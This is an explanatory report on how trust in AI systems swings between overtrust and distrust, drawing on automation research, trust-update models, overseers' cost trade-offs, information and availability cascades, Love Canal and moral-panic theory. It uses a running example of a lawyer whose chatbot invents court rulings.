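# Swings in public and institutional trust in AI systems, and their effect on oversight

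## What trust, reliance and oversight mean, and what counts as a swing

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI), whether they check a system's answers one at a time or write the law that governs it, can make two mistakes. They can accept a system that does not deserve trust, or reject one that would have helped. Both mistakes are older than modern AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, opens with examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the controllers' potential benefits.

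*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that people will blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody who deals with it understands it. A further worry with AI is that a public, a company or a government may swing from one mistake to the other, adopting a system out of enthusiasm and then banning it because of a headline.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

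Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for past court rulings that support her argument. She cannot tell at a glance whether the rulings are real, and a false one would embarrass her in front of a judge. Her trust is her expectation that the chatbot will help her despite that risk.

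Reliance is what she does with the answer, such as pasting the rulings into her brief. Many researchers blur trust and reliance. The most widely used definition of trust, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is already close to an action. Lee and See separate the steps: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. On this view, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill affect whether one leads to the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also use language models to save effort or to explore what the models can do. Reliance can therefore rise while trust falls. For example, a lawyer with a filing due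 at midnight may rely on a chatbot she thinks poorly of.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI that explains its outputs, treats trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of system properties such as competence and reliability. For the lawyer, the chatbot's trustworthiness depends on how many of the rulings it cites exist and support her point. It also depends on the task, since a chatbot that summarizes contracts well may still be bad at finding precedents.

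Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. A lawyer has poor resolution if she has about the same middling trust in a chatbot that invents one in three of the rulings it cites as in one that invents one in a thousand, even if her trust is about right on average.

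Research on automation usually calls the two failures of reliance misuse and disuse, terms that come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, or acting on a machine's output more than its performance justifies. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help, and Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause it. The lawyer overrelies if she files the brief without looking up the rulings. Lawyers have done this, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite a brief with six rulings that a language model had made up. Disuse would be if the lawyer, after one such embarrassment, never opened the tool again and spent days on searches it would have done correctly in minutes.

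Counting how often people follow a system is not enough to show whether they rely on it well. Suppose the chatbot returns 100 rulings, 90 of them real. One lawyer looks up every ruling, keeps the 90 real ones and drops the 10 false ones. A second lawyer throws out 10 at random and, on average, keeps 81 real rulings and 9 false ones. Both followed the chatbot 90 times out of 100, but only the first could tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt that ability as their definition of appropriate reliance and warn that people who simply comply with an accurate system can appear to rely on it well.

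According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used the number of times a user goes along with an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. So when a study reports that trust fell, readers first need to check whether the researchers asked people how they felt or observed what they did.

Overreliance also leaves more evidence than disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that the number of reports involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. Such a database can hardly record disuse, because leaving a useful tool unused doesn't cause an incident.

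### Trust in the system, its maker and its regulator

The lawyer may trust the chatbot to find rulings, distrust the company behind it with her clients' secrets, and doubt that any regulator would notice a leak. Any one of these attitudes can change without the others. Lee and See report research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organization depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated them fairly. Other work they review found no reliable link between people's general tendency to trust and their trust in particular partners. None of that research concerned AI companies or AI regulators, so applying it to them is an inference, though a natural one.

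One kind of trust can also stand in for another. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, confidence in a regulator could lead a user to accept a system they know nothing about, and anger at a company could turn a user against a product that works. Answers to a survey question that covers only whether people "trust AI" don't separate trust in the system from trust in the company or regulator behind it.

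### Three levels of oversight

Oversight happens at three levels. A person checks an output, an organization decides whether and how to use a system, and a regulator or legislature makes and enforces rules. In the example, the lawyer looks up the rulings, her firm's partners decide whether staff may use the chatbot, and public authorities decide what its maker may sell.

Researchers divide oversight in slightly different ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) contrasts human with institutional oversight. The division into three follows the decisions people have to make, and the European Union's AI Act contains a version of each for the systems it classes as high-risk.

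*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires makers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the human overseer understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The article doesn't warn against rejecting good advice, although overseers face that risk too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes the trade-off between automation bias and doing everything oneself as a main concern of the older automation research.

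The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that deploy a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organization has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay. The article sets no conditions for resuming use.

Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order its maker or user to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the maker or user does not comply, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months.

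*Article 79* has applied since 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in a package of amendments, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in its guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The organization's duties under *Article 26* now begin on 2 December 2027 for one list of uses and on 2 August 2028 for another.

The levels can partly replace one another. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide that repeats the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, says that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The levels also differ in how much harm a mistake does. A lawyer who wrongly discards one ruling loses a few minutes, a firm that wrongly bans the tool loses its help on every case, and a legislature's mistake binds everyone until it amends the law.

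### A test for a swing

Some changes in trust are harmless. In this report, a swing is a large, quick change in trust without a matching change in trustworthiness. Whether the change later reverses also helps to identify a swing.

A change of 10 percentage points in a year is a reasonable mark for a large change in public trust. *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (Smith, 1994) examined the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults. Attitudes that moved steadily in one direction changed by an average of 1.1 points a year, and jumps of at least 10 points in one year or 15 in two occurred only 36 times in about 2,600 intervals. Smith studied older and more familiar subjects than AI, though, and people may hold firmer views on those. Smith also traced ten of the 36 jumps to changes in the survey itself, including a shift of about 18 points in confidence in education caused by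 the question's position in the survey. Percentages don't apply to a single person or organization, so the sign of a large change there is a change in conduct, such as a firm going from unrestricted use to a ban.

A swing in trust happens faster than a drift. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a gradual change it calls calibration debt, in which users have one satisfactory experience after another, their reliance grows faster than the system's performance warrants, and severe failures are too rare to correct them. This error is serious and possibly more common than a swing, but it builds up too gradually to count as one. A rapid change in trust is not inherently a fault. Lee and See consider it a virtue when a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a machine can do.

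Reversal means that the change undoes an earlier one or is soon undone, as when a firm bans a chatbot in April and readmits the same version in June. If the firm learned nothing new in between, at least one of the two decisions was probably wrong. But reversals can have good reasons. In Smith's data, American support for military spending rose between 1978 and 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, and was back at its 1978 level by 1982, when those crises had faded and the country had rearmed. Since a reversal may take years to appear, a case that meets the other three conditions counts as a swing even before any reversal occurs.

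Mismatch is the hardest condition to judge. Suppose the partners at the law firm learn in April that their chatbot has been inventing one ruling in five all along, and ban it the same day. Their trust has collapsed, although the chatbot is no less trustworthy than it was in March. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that altering the system's ability to do its job would alter the trust, and distrust as warranted if the system's lack of trustworthiness causes it. The partners' distrust is warranted, because they would have kept a sound chatbot. Their trust was too high before and is now more accurate. A loss of trust after real evidence of danger therefore does not meet the mismatch condition, however sudden it is. If the partners had banned the chatbot because of a news story about a different product,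 without asking whether theirs had the same fault, they would have banned a sound one just as readily, and the ban would be part of a swing.

Smith's survey has a likely example of each kind in a single series. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government fell by 16 points between 1973 and 1974, in response to the real misconduct that the Watergate disclosures revealed. It rose by about 15 points between 1976 and 1977, which Smith attributes to the honeymoon that new presidents enjoy, and fell by about 16 the year after. The rise looks much more like a swing than the Watergate fall does, since the new administration had barely had time to earn the added confidence.

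A loss of trust can be partly justified and still go too far. The partners may be right to drop the faulty chatbot but wrong to forbid every other AI tool. Often, too, nobody knows at the time how trustworthy a system is. A firm or regulator that suspends a system while it investigates may be acting sensibly even if it later finds nothing wrong, so it is fairer to judge the decision by the evidence people had, or could easily have obtained, when they made it.

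### The questions and the evidence

The questions about swings are how fast trust in AI moves between too much and too little, whether that movement makes oversight decisions worse, and which institutions steady it. Swings may make those decisions worse or better, because alarm can lead to hasty rules but also to necessary ones that had been delayed by lack of attention.

Theories of how one person's trust changes, and of how cascades and moral panics spread, offer mechanisms and predictions. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single error because the researcher controls how good the system is. Studies of officials and professionals at work show whether the same effects persist despite training, routine and responsibility. Surveys and news analysis track whole populations over time, case reports follow particular bans and their reversals, and policy history shows whether government policy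 changed along with public opinion. For older technologies, enough time has passed to judge the rules that followed a disaster.

These sources disagree partly because they study different people over different lengths of time. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who may react to a machine's mistakes differently from a radiologist or a judge. An experiment can detect a change in reliance within minutes, while a national survey compares attitudes a year or more apart and will miss any trust lost and regained in between.

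## Theory: how one person's trust in a machine rises and falls

People learn how far to trust a machine mostly by watching what it does, so their trust depends on how much of its behavior they see. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust guides reliance, reliance determines what the person observes, and those observations change trust. A lawyer who trusts her chatbot uses it, sees how some of its answers turn out, and then trusts it a little more or less.

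### How use and checking limit what a person learns

A person who stops using a machine also stops learning about it. If the lawyer gives up on the chatbot after it invents a ruling, and its maker fixes the fault a month later, she won't learn of the fix from her own experience. In early experiments, operators' trust in automatic controllers did not fully recover after the controllers became more reliable. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators had switched to manual control and could no longer see how the controllers performed. The problem is smaller with a machine that people can watch without relying on it, such as one that marks possible targets on a screen.

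The loop can also magnify small differences. Two people may start with almost the same trust in the machine, but one tries it and the other works by hand. The first sees it succeed and trusts it more, while the second doesn't see how it performs and may trust it less.

The organization theorists Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias appears even if people only try an option less often instead of dropping it. In Denrell's example, a learner tries something whose true average payoff is zero. After two tries, the learner makes ten more if the average so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. An early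 average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because ten new results dilute it, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final averages are too low on average, and about 59% of learners end up underestimating the option. The learners calculate their averages correctly, so the bias comes entirely from how much evidence they collect.

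A person who uses a machine but never checks it has the opposite problem, because they can miss its errors. An invented ruling looks like a real one, so a lawyer who files a brief without checking it can't tell whether the rulings it cites exist. Lee and See note that people may monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, and their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. Denrell's proof also covers this case. If good early results lead people to gather less evidence, their final estimates are too high on average. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds the same asymmetry into a simulation of AI users. Simulated users who verify an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked receive a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism.

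The direction of the error therefore depends on how failures come to light. If they are obvious in use, as when a program written by AI won't run, people who distrust the system learn too little because they avoid it. People who trust the system learn too little when failures show up only in a check, since they often don't check. The lawyer could make both mistakes, filing unchecked briefs for months until a judge finds a false ruling, then abandoning the chatbot for good. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a study by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback about an AI's performance used rules of thumb that produced both overreliance and underreliance.

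### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the step from observation to trust into arithmetic. They wanted a formula with three properties that earlier experiments had found: trust depends on what it was a moment before, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles down as experience accumulates. Their model represents trust by a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing an uncertain belief about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is the predicted level of trust:

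trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Every success adds a fixed success weight to *a*, and every failure adds a fixed failure weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before any experience with the machine.

Suppose the lawyer starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which puts her trust at 2/3, and gives each success a weight of 1. After 20 correct rulings, *a* is 22 and her trust is 22/23, or about 0.96. Then the chatbot invents a ruling. If she gives the failure a weight of 5, *b* rises to 6 and her trust falls to 22/28, or about 0.79. Her trust returns to 22/23 when *a* reaches 132, which requires 110 more successes without another failure. If she gives the failure a weight of 1, her trust falls only to 22/24, or about 0.92, and 22 more successes restore it.

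Failures can move trust more than successes even when the person weights them equally. With both weights at 1, one more success would have raised the lawyer's trust by about 0.2 percentage points, while the failure lowered it by 4. She already expected the chatbot to succeed, so she would have learned little from another success. So a sharper reaction to failure is not by itself a sign of bias.

The weight of 5 is harder to defend if trust is meant to track how often the chatbot is right. It has made one mistake in 21 rulings, a rate of about 5%, but she now trusts it as if it failed about one time in five. Nor does the distortion wear off. In Guo and Yang's model, the trust of a person who works with a machine of constant reliability *r* eventually settles at

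*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

If a chatbot is right 96% of the time, trust in it is 0.96 when successes and failures count equally, and about 0.83 when a failure counts five times as much as a success.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who had each done 100 trials with simulated drones. Most weighted failures more heavily than successes. The model tracked most people's reported trust well, but it fitted badly for some whose trust fluctuated throughout. Four others almost always reported very low trust.

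### Why experience should steady trust, and what could upset it

In the tally model, a single failure matters less as the record grows. Suppose the lawyer has looked up 1,000 of the chatbot's rulings, found 960 real and 40 false, and still gives failures a weight of 5. Her trust is then about 0.827. One more false ruling lowers it to about 0.824, and even ten in a row lower it only to 0.793. So if an experienced user's trust collapses, something other than an ordinary error must have caused it.

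Forgetting is one possibility. The tally gives an event from two years ago as much weight as one from this morning. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, instead modeled trust as a product of ordinary memory, in which recent and frequent experiences count most and older ones fade. A simpler rule, which Denrell also analyzed, illustrates the effect. Suppose each success moves the lawyer's trust a tenth of the way toward 1, and each failure moves it a tenth of the way toward 0. A false ruling then cuts her trust from 0.96 to about 0.86, whether she has used the chatbot 20 times or 20,000, and 12 successes restore it.

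The two rules predict different swings in trust. If people keep a tally, experienced users' trust should change little after a fault but take a long time to recover fully. If their memories fade, experienced users should react about as strongly as new ones and recover quickly. Lee and See report that an equation in which the effect of a fault fades exponentially explained 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on automatic controllers, which suggests that memories fade at least somewhat.

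Even when memory fades, early failures can reduce trust more than later ones. Lebiere and colleagues simulated users who could get help with a search from an automated assistant, which was right 70% of the time, or from a slower human who was always right. In one version of the task, the simulated users chose the human 28% of the time. Extra failures by the assistant, scattered at random, raised that to 40%. Concentrating about the same number of extra failures in the first third of the session raised it to 49%, but concentrating them in the middle third had much the same effect as scattering them. Early failures had a larger effect because the simulated users had not yet built up trust in the assistant.

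An experienced user may also decide that the machine's past record no longer applies. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, but a chatbot's maker can replace the model behind it overnight. A lawyer who hears of such a change has good reason to give her 1,000 earlier rulings less weight. She then becomes more like a beginner, whose trust can change a lot after one failure.

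How much a person uses a machine can change abruptly even if their trust in it hardly changes. Lee and See report that operators tended to work by hand when they had little trust in the machine and were confident in their own skill, and that feedback between trust and reliance could drive them to fully automatic or fully manual control. If the lawyer uses the chatbot only as long as she trusts it more than her own searching, a fall in trust from 0.827 to 0.824 could be enough to make her stop. Someone who saw only that she had stopped would wrongly infer that her trust had collapsed. The tally of her own successes also leaves out any failures she hears about from colleagues or the news.

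### What a mistaken belief costs an overseer

The harm a miscalibrated belief does depends on the decision it leads to. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 AI outputs worth 5 each, and 4% of them are wrong. Checking an output costs 1 and always allows staff to find and correct any error. A missed error costs 50, including the lost value of the output.

If the firm uses everything unchecked, it gains 5,000 and loses 40 × 50 = 2,000, which leaves 3,000. If it checks everything, it pays 1,000 for the checks and keeps 4,000. If it suspends the system, it gets nothing. If a missed error costs 500 instead of 50, the 40 errors cost 20,000, and the firm loses 15,000 by using everything unchecked.

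| Decision | Result if a missed error costs 50 | Result if a missed error costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use | 3,000 | −15,000 |
| Checked use | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 |

Checking is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the loss from a missed error is greater than the resources a check uses. The break-even error rate is therefore 2% if the loss is 50 times what a check uses, and 0.2% if it is 500 times. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the same reasoning for short briefs on company accounts. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking every line is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

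An overseer who believes the error rate is 0.1% expects one error in the 1,000 outputs. She won't spend 1,000 on checks to avoid a loss of 50, or even 500, so she skips them. Compared with checking, her overtrust costs the firm 1,000 if errors are mild (50 each) and 19,000 if they are severe (500 each). An overseer who distrusts the system so much that she suspends it costs the firm 4,000 in either case. Distrust is therefore the more expensive mistake when errors are mild and overtrust when they are severe, so an institution can't decide which to guard against more from the error rate alone.

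An overseer who checks outputs is unlikely to come to believe that a system is wrong 0.1% of the time when it is actually wrong 4% of the time. In the tally model with equal weights, an overseer who starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 reaches that belief after 997 successes in a row, and such a system will practically never produce that run. But if she counts every output that nobody complained about as a success, she can reach it without checking any. Even a small random sample would probably correct her belief. Checking 100 outputs costs 100 and has about a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

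The cost comparison leaves out this benefit because it counts only the errors that checks catch. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, argues that as errors become rarer, checking serves less to catch them and more to keep users' trust calibrated. An overseer who stops all checks because the expected savings are too small also loses her main way of noticing that the system has got worse.

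The comparison also assumes that checking catches every error. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so verifying a system's output can take more work as the system gets more accurate.

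If a check catches every error and costs less than the output is worth, a firm does better to use the system with checks than to suspend it, however often the system errs. But if a missed error costs 500 and reviewers miss more than 8 of the 40 errors, checked use loses money and the firm does better to suspend. If no workable check exists, suspension is better than unchecked use above a certain error rate, which is 1% if a missed error costs 500 and 10% if it costs 50.

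Checking can also take too much effort to be worthwhile. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, concludes that full review is worth doing for work such as extracting data from forms, where checking takes much less effort than producing the output, but not for work that rests on judgment, where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision oneself.

Both models simplify in other ways. The cost comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, although one disaster can do more harm than hundreds of slips. The tally assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns it at once. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limitation. The tally also counts all failures alike, but Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, because people can learn to work around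 a fault they understand.

Both models take the system's error rate as given, though developers may make less safe products when nobody is checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as a decision to monitor less often. One type of user checks every time until the product has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time, and returns to checking every time after catching an unsafe result. Developers save money by making unsafe products but may pay a penalty.

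In simulations where the penalty for an unsafe product was smaller than the savings from making one, developers kept their products safe if monitoring cost users very little. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit of a safe product, users relaxed, developers became careless, users grew vigilant again, and the cycle repeated. When a check cost a quarter of that benefit, most users stopped monitoring, developers took advantage, and users abandoned the technology. Some of these falls in trust would not count as swings, because the products had become less safe.

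## Theory: how alarm or confidence spreads through a public

Few people can test an AI system thoroughly, so most base their view of it partly on what others do and say. A false impression can therefore spread to many people who have never seen the system succeed or fail. Economists, legal scholars and sociologists have tried to explain how this happens, and their theories differ on how long such an impression should last.

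### Copying other people's choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can all make the same mistake by copying one another, even if nobody punishes dissent. In the model, people choose one after another. Each person has one piece of private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

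Suppose law firms decide one after another whether to adopt a new chatbot. The chatbot is equally likely to be worth adopting or not, and each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. The first firm relies on its own trial and adopts if it goes well. The second firm can infer the result of that trial from the first firm's choice. If the first firm adopted and the second firm's trial also goes well, the second adopts too. If the second firm's trial goes badly, the two results cancel out, and under the model's tie-breaking rule the firm tosses a coin.

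If both firms adopt, the third knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did. Even if its own trial goes badly, the evidence as a whole still favors adopting, so it adopts whatever its trial shows. The fourth firm therefore learns nothing from the third's choice. It is in the same position as the third and also adopts, as does every firm after it. This is called an information cascade. Two rejections at the start set off a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two firms make different choices, the third is in the same position as the first.

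Suppose the chatbot is in fact worth adopting. The first firm adopts with probability 2/3. The second then adopts with probability 5/6, because its trial goes well two times in three and it wins the coin toss half the rest of the time. So the chance that both adopt is 5/9. By the same reasoning, the chance that both reject is 2/9. The remaining 2/9 are splits, which restart the process, so the odds of a right cascade against a wrong one stay at 5 to 2. About two cascades in seven therefore settle on the wrong answer. If private evidence is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

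chance of a right cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

Cascades also start early, with only about a 0.05% chance that none has begun after ten firms. The thousandth firm is therefore right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the first firm's 67%. If the firms had published their trial results instead, the majority of 101 trials would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

People seem to copy in this way even when the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had already done so.

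### Why a cascade can collapse

In a cascade, a thousand adoptions are no stronger evidence than the first two, because nearly all of them are copies. After two adoptions, the next firm should put the chance that the chatbot is good at 5/7, before it looks at its own trial, and after a thousand the figure is the same. A bad trial lowers it to 5/9, or about 56%, which is still just above half, so the firm adopts anyway.

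Now suppose a newspaper reports that the chatbot failed a test. Even if such tests are right only 57% of the time, the report is enough to make a firm whose own trial went badly reject the chatbot. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public information weaker than a single person's private evidence can break a cascade, no matter how many people have joined it.

A broken cascade does not always reverse. Suppose the published test is as reliable as a firm's own trial. Firms start to act on their own trials again. Adoption resumes permanently once good trials outnumber bad ones by one, while a cascade of rejection starts if bad trials get ahead by two. With these numbers, the industry abandons a good chatbot in one case out of seven and a bad one in four out of seven.

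Fragility can therefore improve decisions, even though some reversals are mistakes. The firms would be right 56% of the time if they ignored the failed test and kept adopting, but they end up right 73% of the time if they respond to it. Bikhchandani and colleagues found a similar benefit in an example where private evidence is right 75% of the time. The chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade rose from 81% with no public information to 98% with an average of ten public reports.

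Some reversals happen even though the right choice hasn't changed. In another of their examples, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the first 100 people have decided. If people could see one another's evidence, their behavior would change about 5% of the time. When they see only one another's choices, it changes more than 9.3% of the time, so at least 46% of the reversals are swings with no real cause. People in the example know that the right choice might have changed, and because their cascade is based on little evidence, a few misleading signals persuade them that it has. Trust in AI may be especially prone to such swings, since users often can't tell whether a chatbot's maker has replaced the model behind it.

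The order in which people choose also matters. If the best-informed firm chooses first, all the others copy it, and the whole industry relies on a single trial. A well-informed firm that chooses late can break a mistaken cascade, because it has reason to trust its own evidence over the crowd's.

The model leaves out a good deal, including that firms talk to one another and can see whether early adopters get into trouble with judges. Both would give firms evidence they lack in a pure cascade. The theory fits best where people can see who uses or bans a system but can't easily learn how well it works.

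### Repeating what other people say

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how talk spreads alarm through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily others can think of examples, and the more those others talk about it in turn. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

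People join in for two reasons. The informational reason is that someone with little evidence of their own believes what others seem to believe. The reputational reason is that people say what will win approval or spare them blame, whether or not they believe it. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, two people say that a waste dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth hears three people who sound worried and becomes worried too, although only two of them meant what they said. As doubters fall silent, people who arrive later may never hear their arguments.

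A little new evidence is enough to end an information cascade because nobody has a reason to hide it. In an availability cascade, the person who presents the evidence may suffer for it. Kuran and Sunstein therefore expect some mistaken beliefs to persist for many years and produce lasting laws, and they propose reforms to shield officials from the pressure these cascades create.

Many of these cascades have promoters, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. These promoters choose a striking incident, repeat it and compare it to disasters people remember. They can be activists, journalists, officials or companies. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits, for instance, publicize the most extravagant damages awards. Many promoters believe their claims, and Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

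### Love Canal and the objections

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, and a school and a neighborhood were later built around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Newspaper stories in 1978 alarmed Lois Gibbs, a resident, who went door to door with a petition and eventually appeared on national television. The state declared a health emergency that August and agreed to move 239 families.

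In Kuran and Sunstein's account of Love Canal, neighbors picked up their fears from one another, and anyone who urged caution risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In May 1980 the press reported a study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it as flawed. Residents took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the waste at Love Canal ever posed a significant risk, and that the money could have saved far more lives if spent on problems such as poor diet.

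Later health studies support this reading only in part. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) found no difference between the residents' overall death rate from 1979 to 1996 and the state's or county's. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) counted about 5% fewer cancers than the state's rates would predict. Bladder cancers were 44% above the expected number and kidney cancers 48% above, but the cases were so few that chance could explain the excess.

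The evidence on births is less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) reports a statistically significant excess of premature births among babies born at Love Canal before the relocation. It also cites an analysis of stored blood samples in which the people who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two chemicals. Because the families moved away, we can't tell from their good health afterward what would have happened if they had stayed. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) notes that people described the case as a "warning signal" for other communities with similar exposures.

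So the alarm may have spread just as Kuran and Sunstein describe and still have been partly right. They allow for this, writing that a reader can dispute one of their cases without disputing their general argument. But it means the theory can't show whether a worry about AI is justified. If journalists and politicians repeat one another's worries about a chatbot, that explains why the worry grew, but someone still has to test the chatbot to find out whether the worry is exaggerated.

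The same process can spread reassurance. In another of Kuran and Sunstein's illustrations, a powerful newspaper columnist dismisses a danger, and a worried person pretends to be calm for fear of the columnist. If enough people do this, most of a society can end up ignoring a serious risk. Likewise, in a law firm whose partners are proud of their chatbot, junior lawyers who find invented rulings may correct them and say nothing. Their colleagues hear of no errors and check less, so the firm comes to rely too much on the chatbot even though several people there know it invents rulings.

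### Moral panic

Sociologists use the term moral panic for a burst of public alarm that is out of proportion to the threat. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the idea in a 1972 book on the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two rival youth groups. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) summarizes his account. People come to see a group, event or thing as a challenge to society's values, and the public picture of it becomes a stereotype. Editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and offer solutions. The alarm then fades or sinks out of view, sometimes quickly and sometimes after a long time.

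In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic. The first is concern, a rise in worry that shows up in polls, news coverage or calls for new laws. The second is hostility toward the people the public blames. The third is consensus, or agreement across a large part of society that the threat is real. The fourth is disproportion, or more concern than the actual harm warrants. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the concern erupts suddenly and usually subsides suddenly too.

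Worry about AI meets some of these criteria more easily than others. Polls can measure concern and consensus, but hostility fits poorly. Orben notes that moral panics usually center on groups with little power, such as children or immigrants, while the critics seem to consider themselves immune. But the companies that make AI are powerful, and many people who worry about AI worry for themselves.

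Orben adapted the idea to technology. In 1941 an American pediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents today might be glad to see their children listening to a radio play instead of looking at a phone. Orben argues that such episodes recur in a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, and people link it to changes in society that already trouble them.
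2. Politicians take up the worry, which can benefit them, but leave it to scientists to find the answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

Orben argues that the cycle wastes research and delays the policies needed to make new technologies benefit society. She does not conclude that the worries are baseless or that governments should ignore them.

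### Whether anyone can tell that a fear is exaggerated

Disproportion is the most disputed of the five criteria for a moral panic. Calling a fear excessive requires knowing how large the danger is, which is often what the two sides are arguing about. Critics of the term therefore suspect that people apply it to whatever worries they don't share. Greco and Brown (2025), in *The Last Moral Panic*, try to tighten the definition by requiring an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat, but someone still has to be able to recognize the exaggeration. They also suggest that advances in AI may limit the concept's use.

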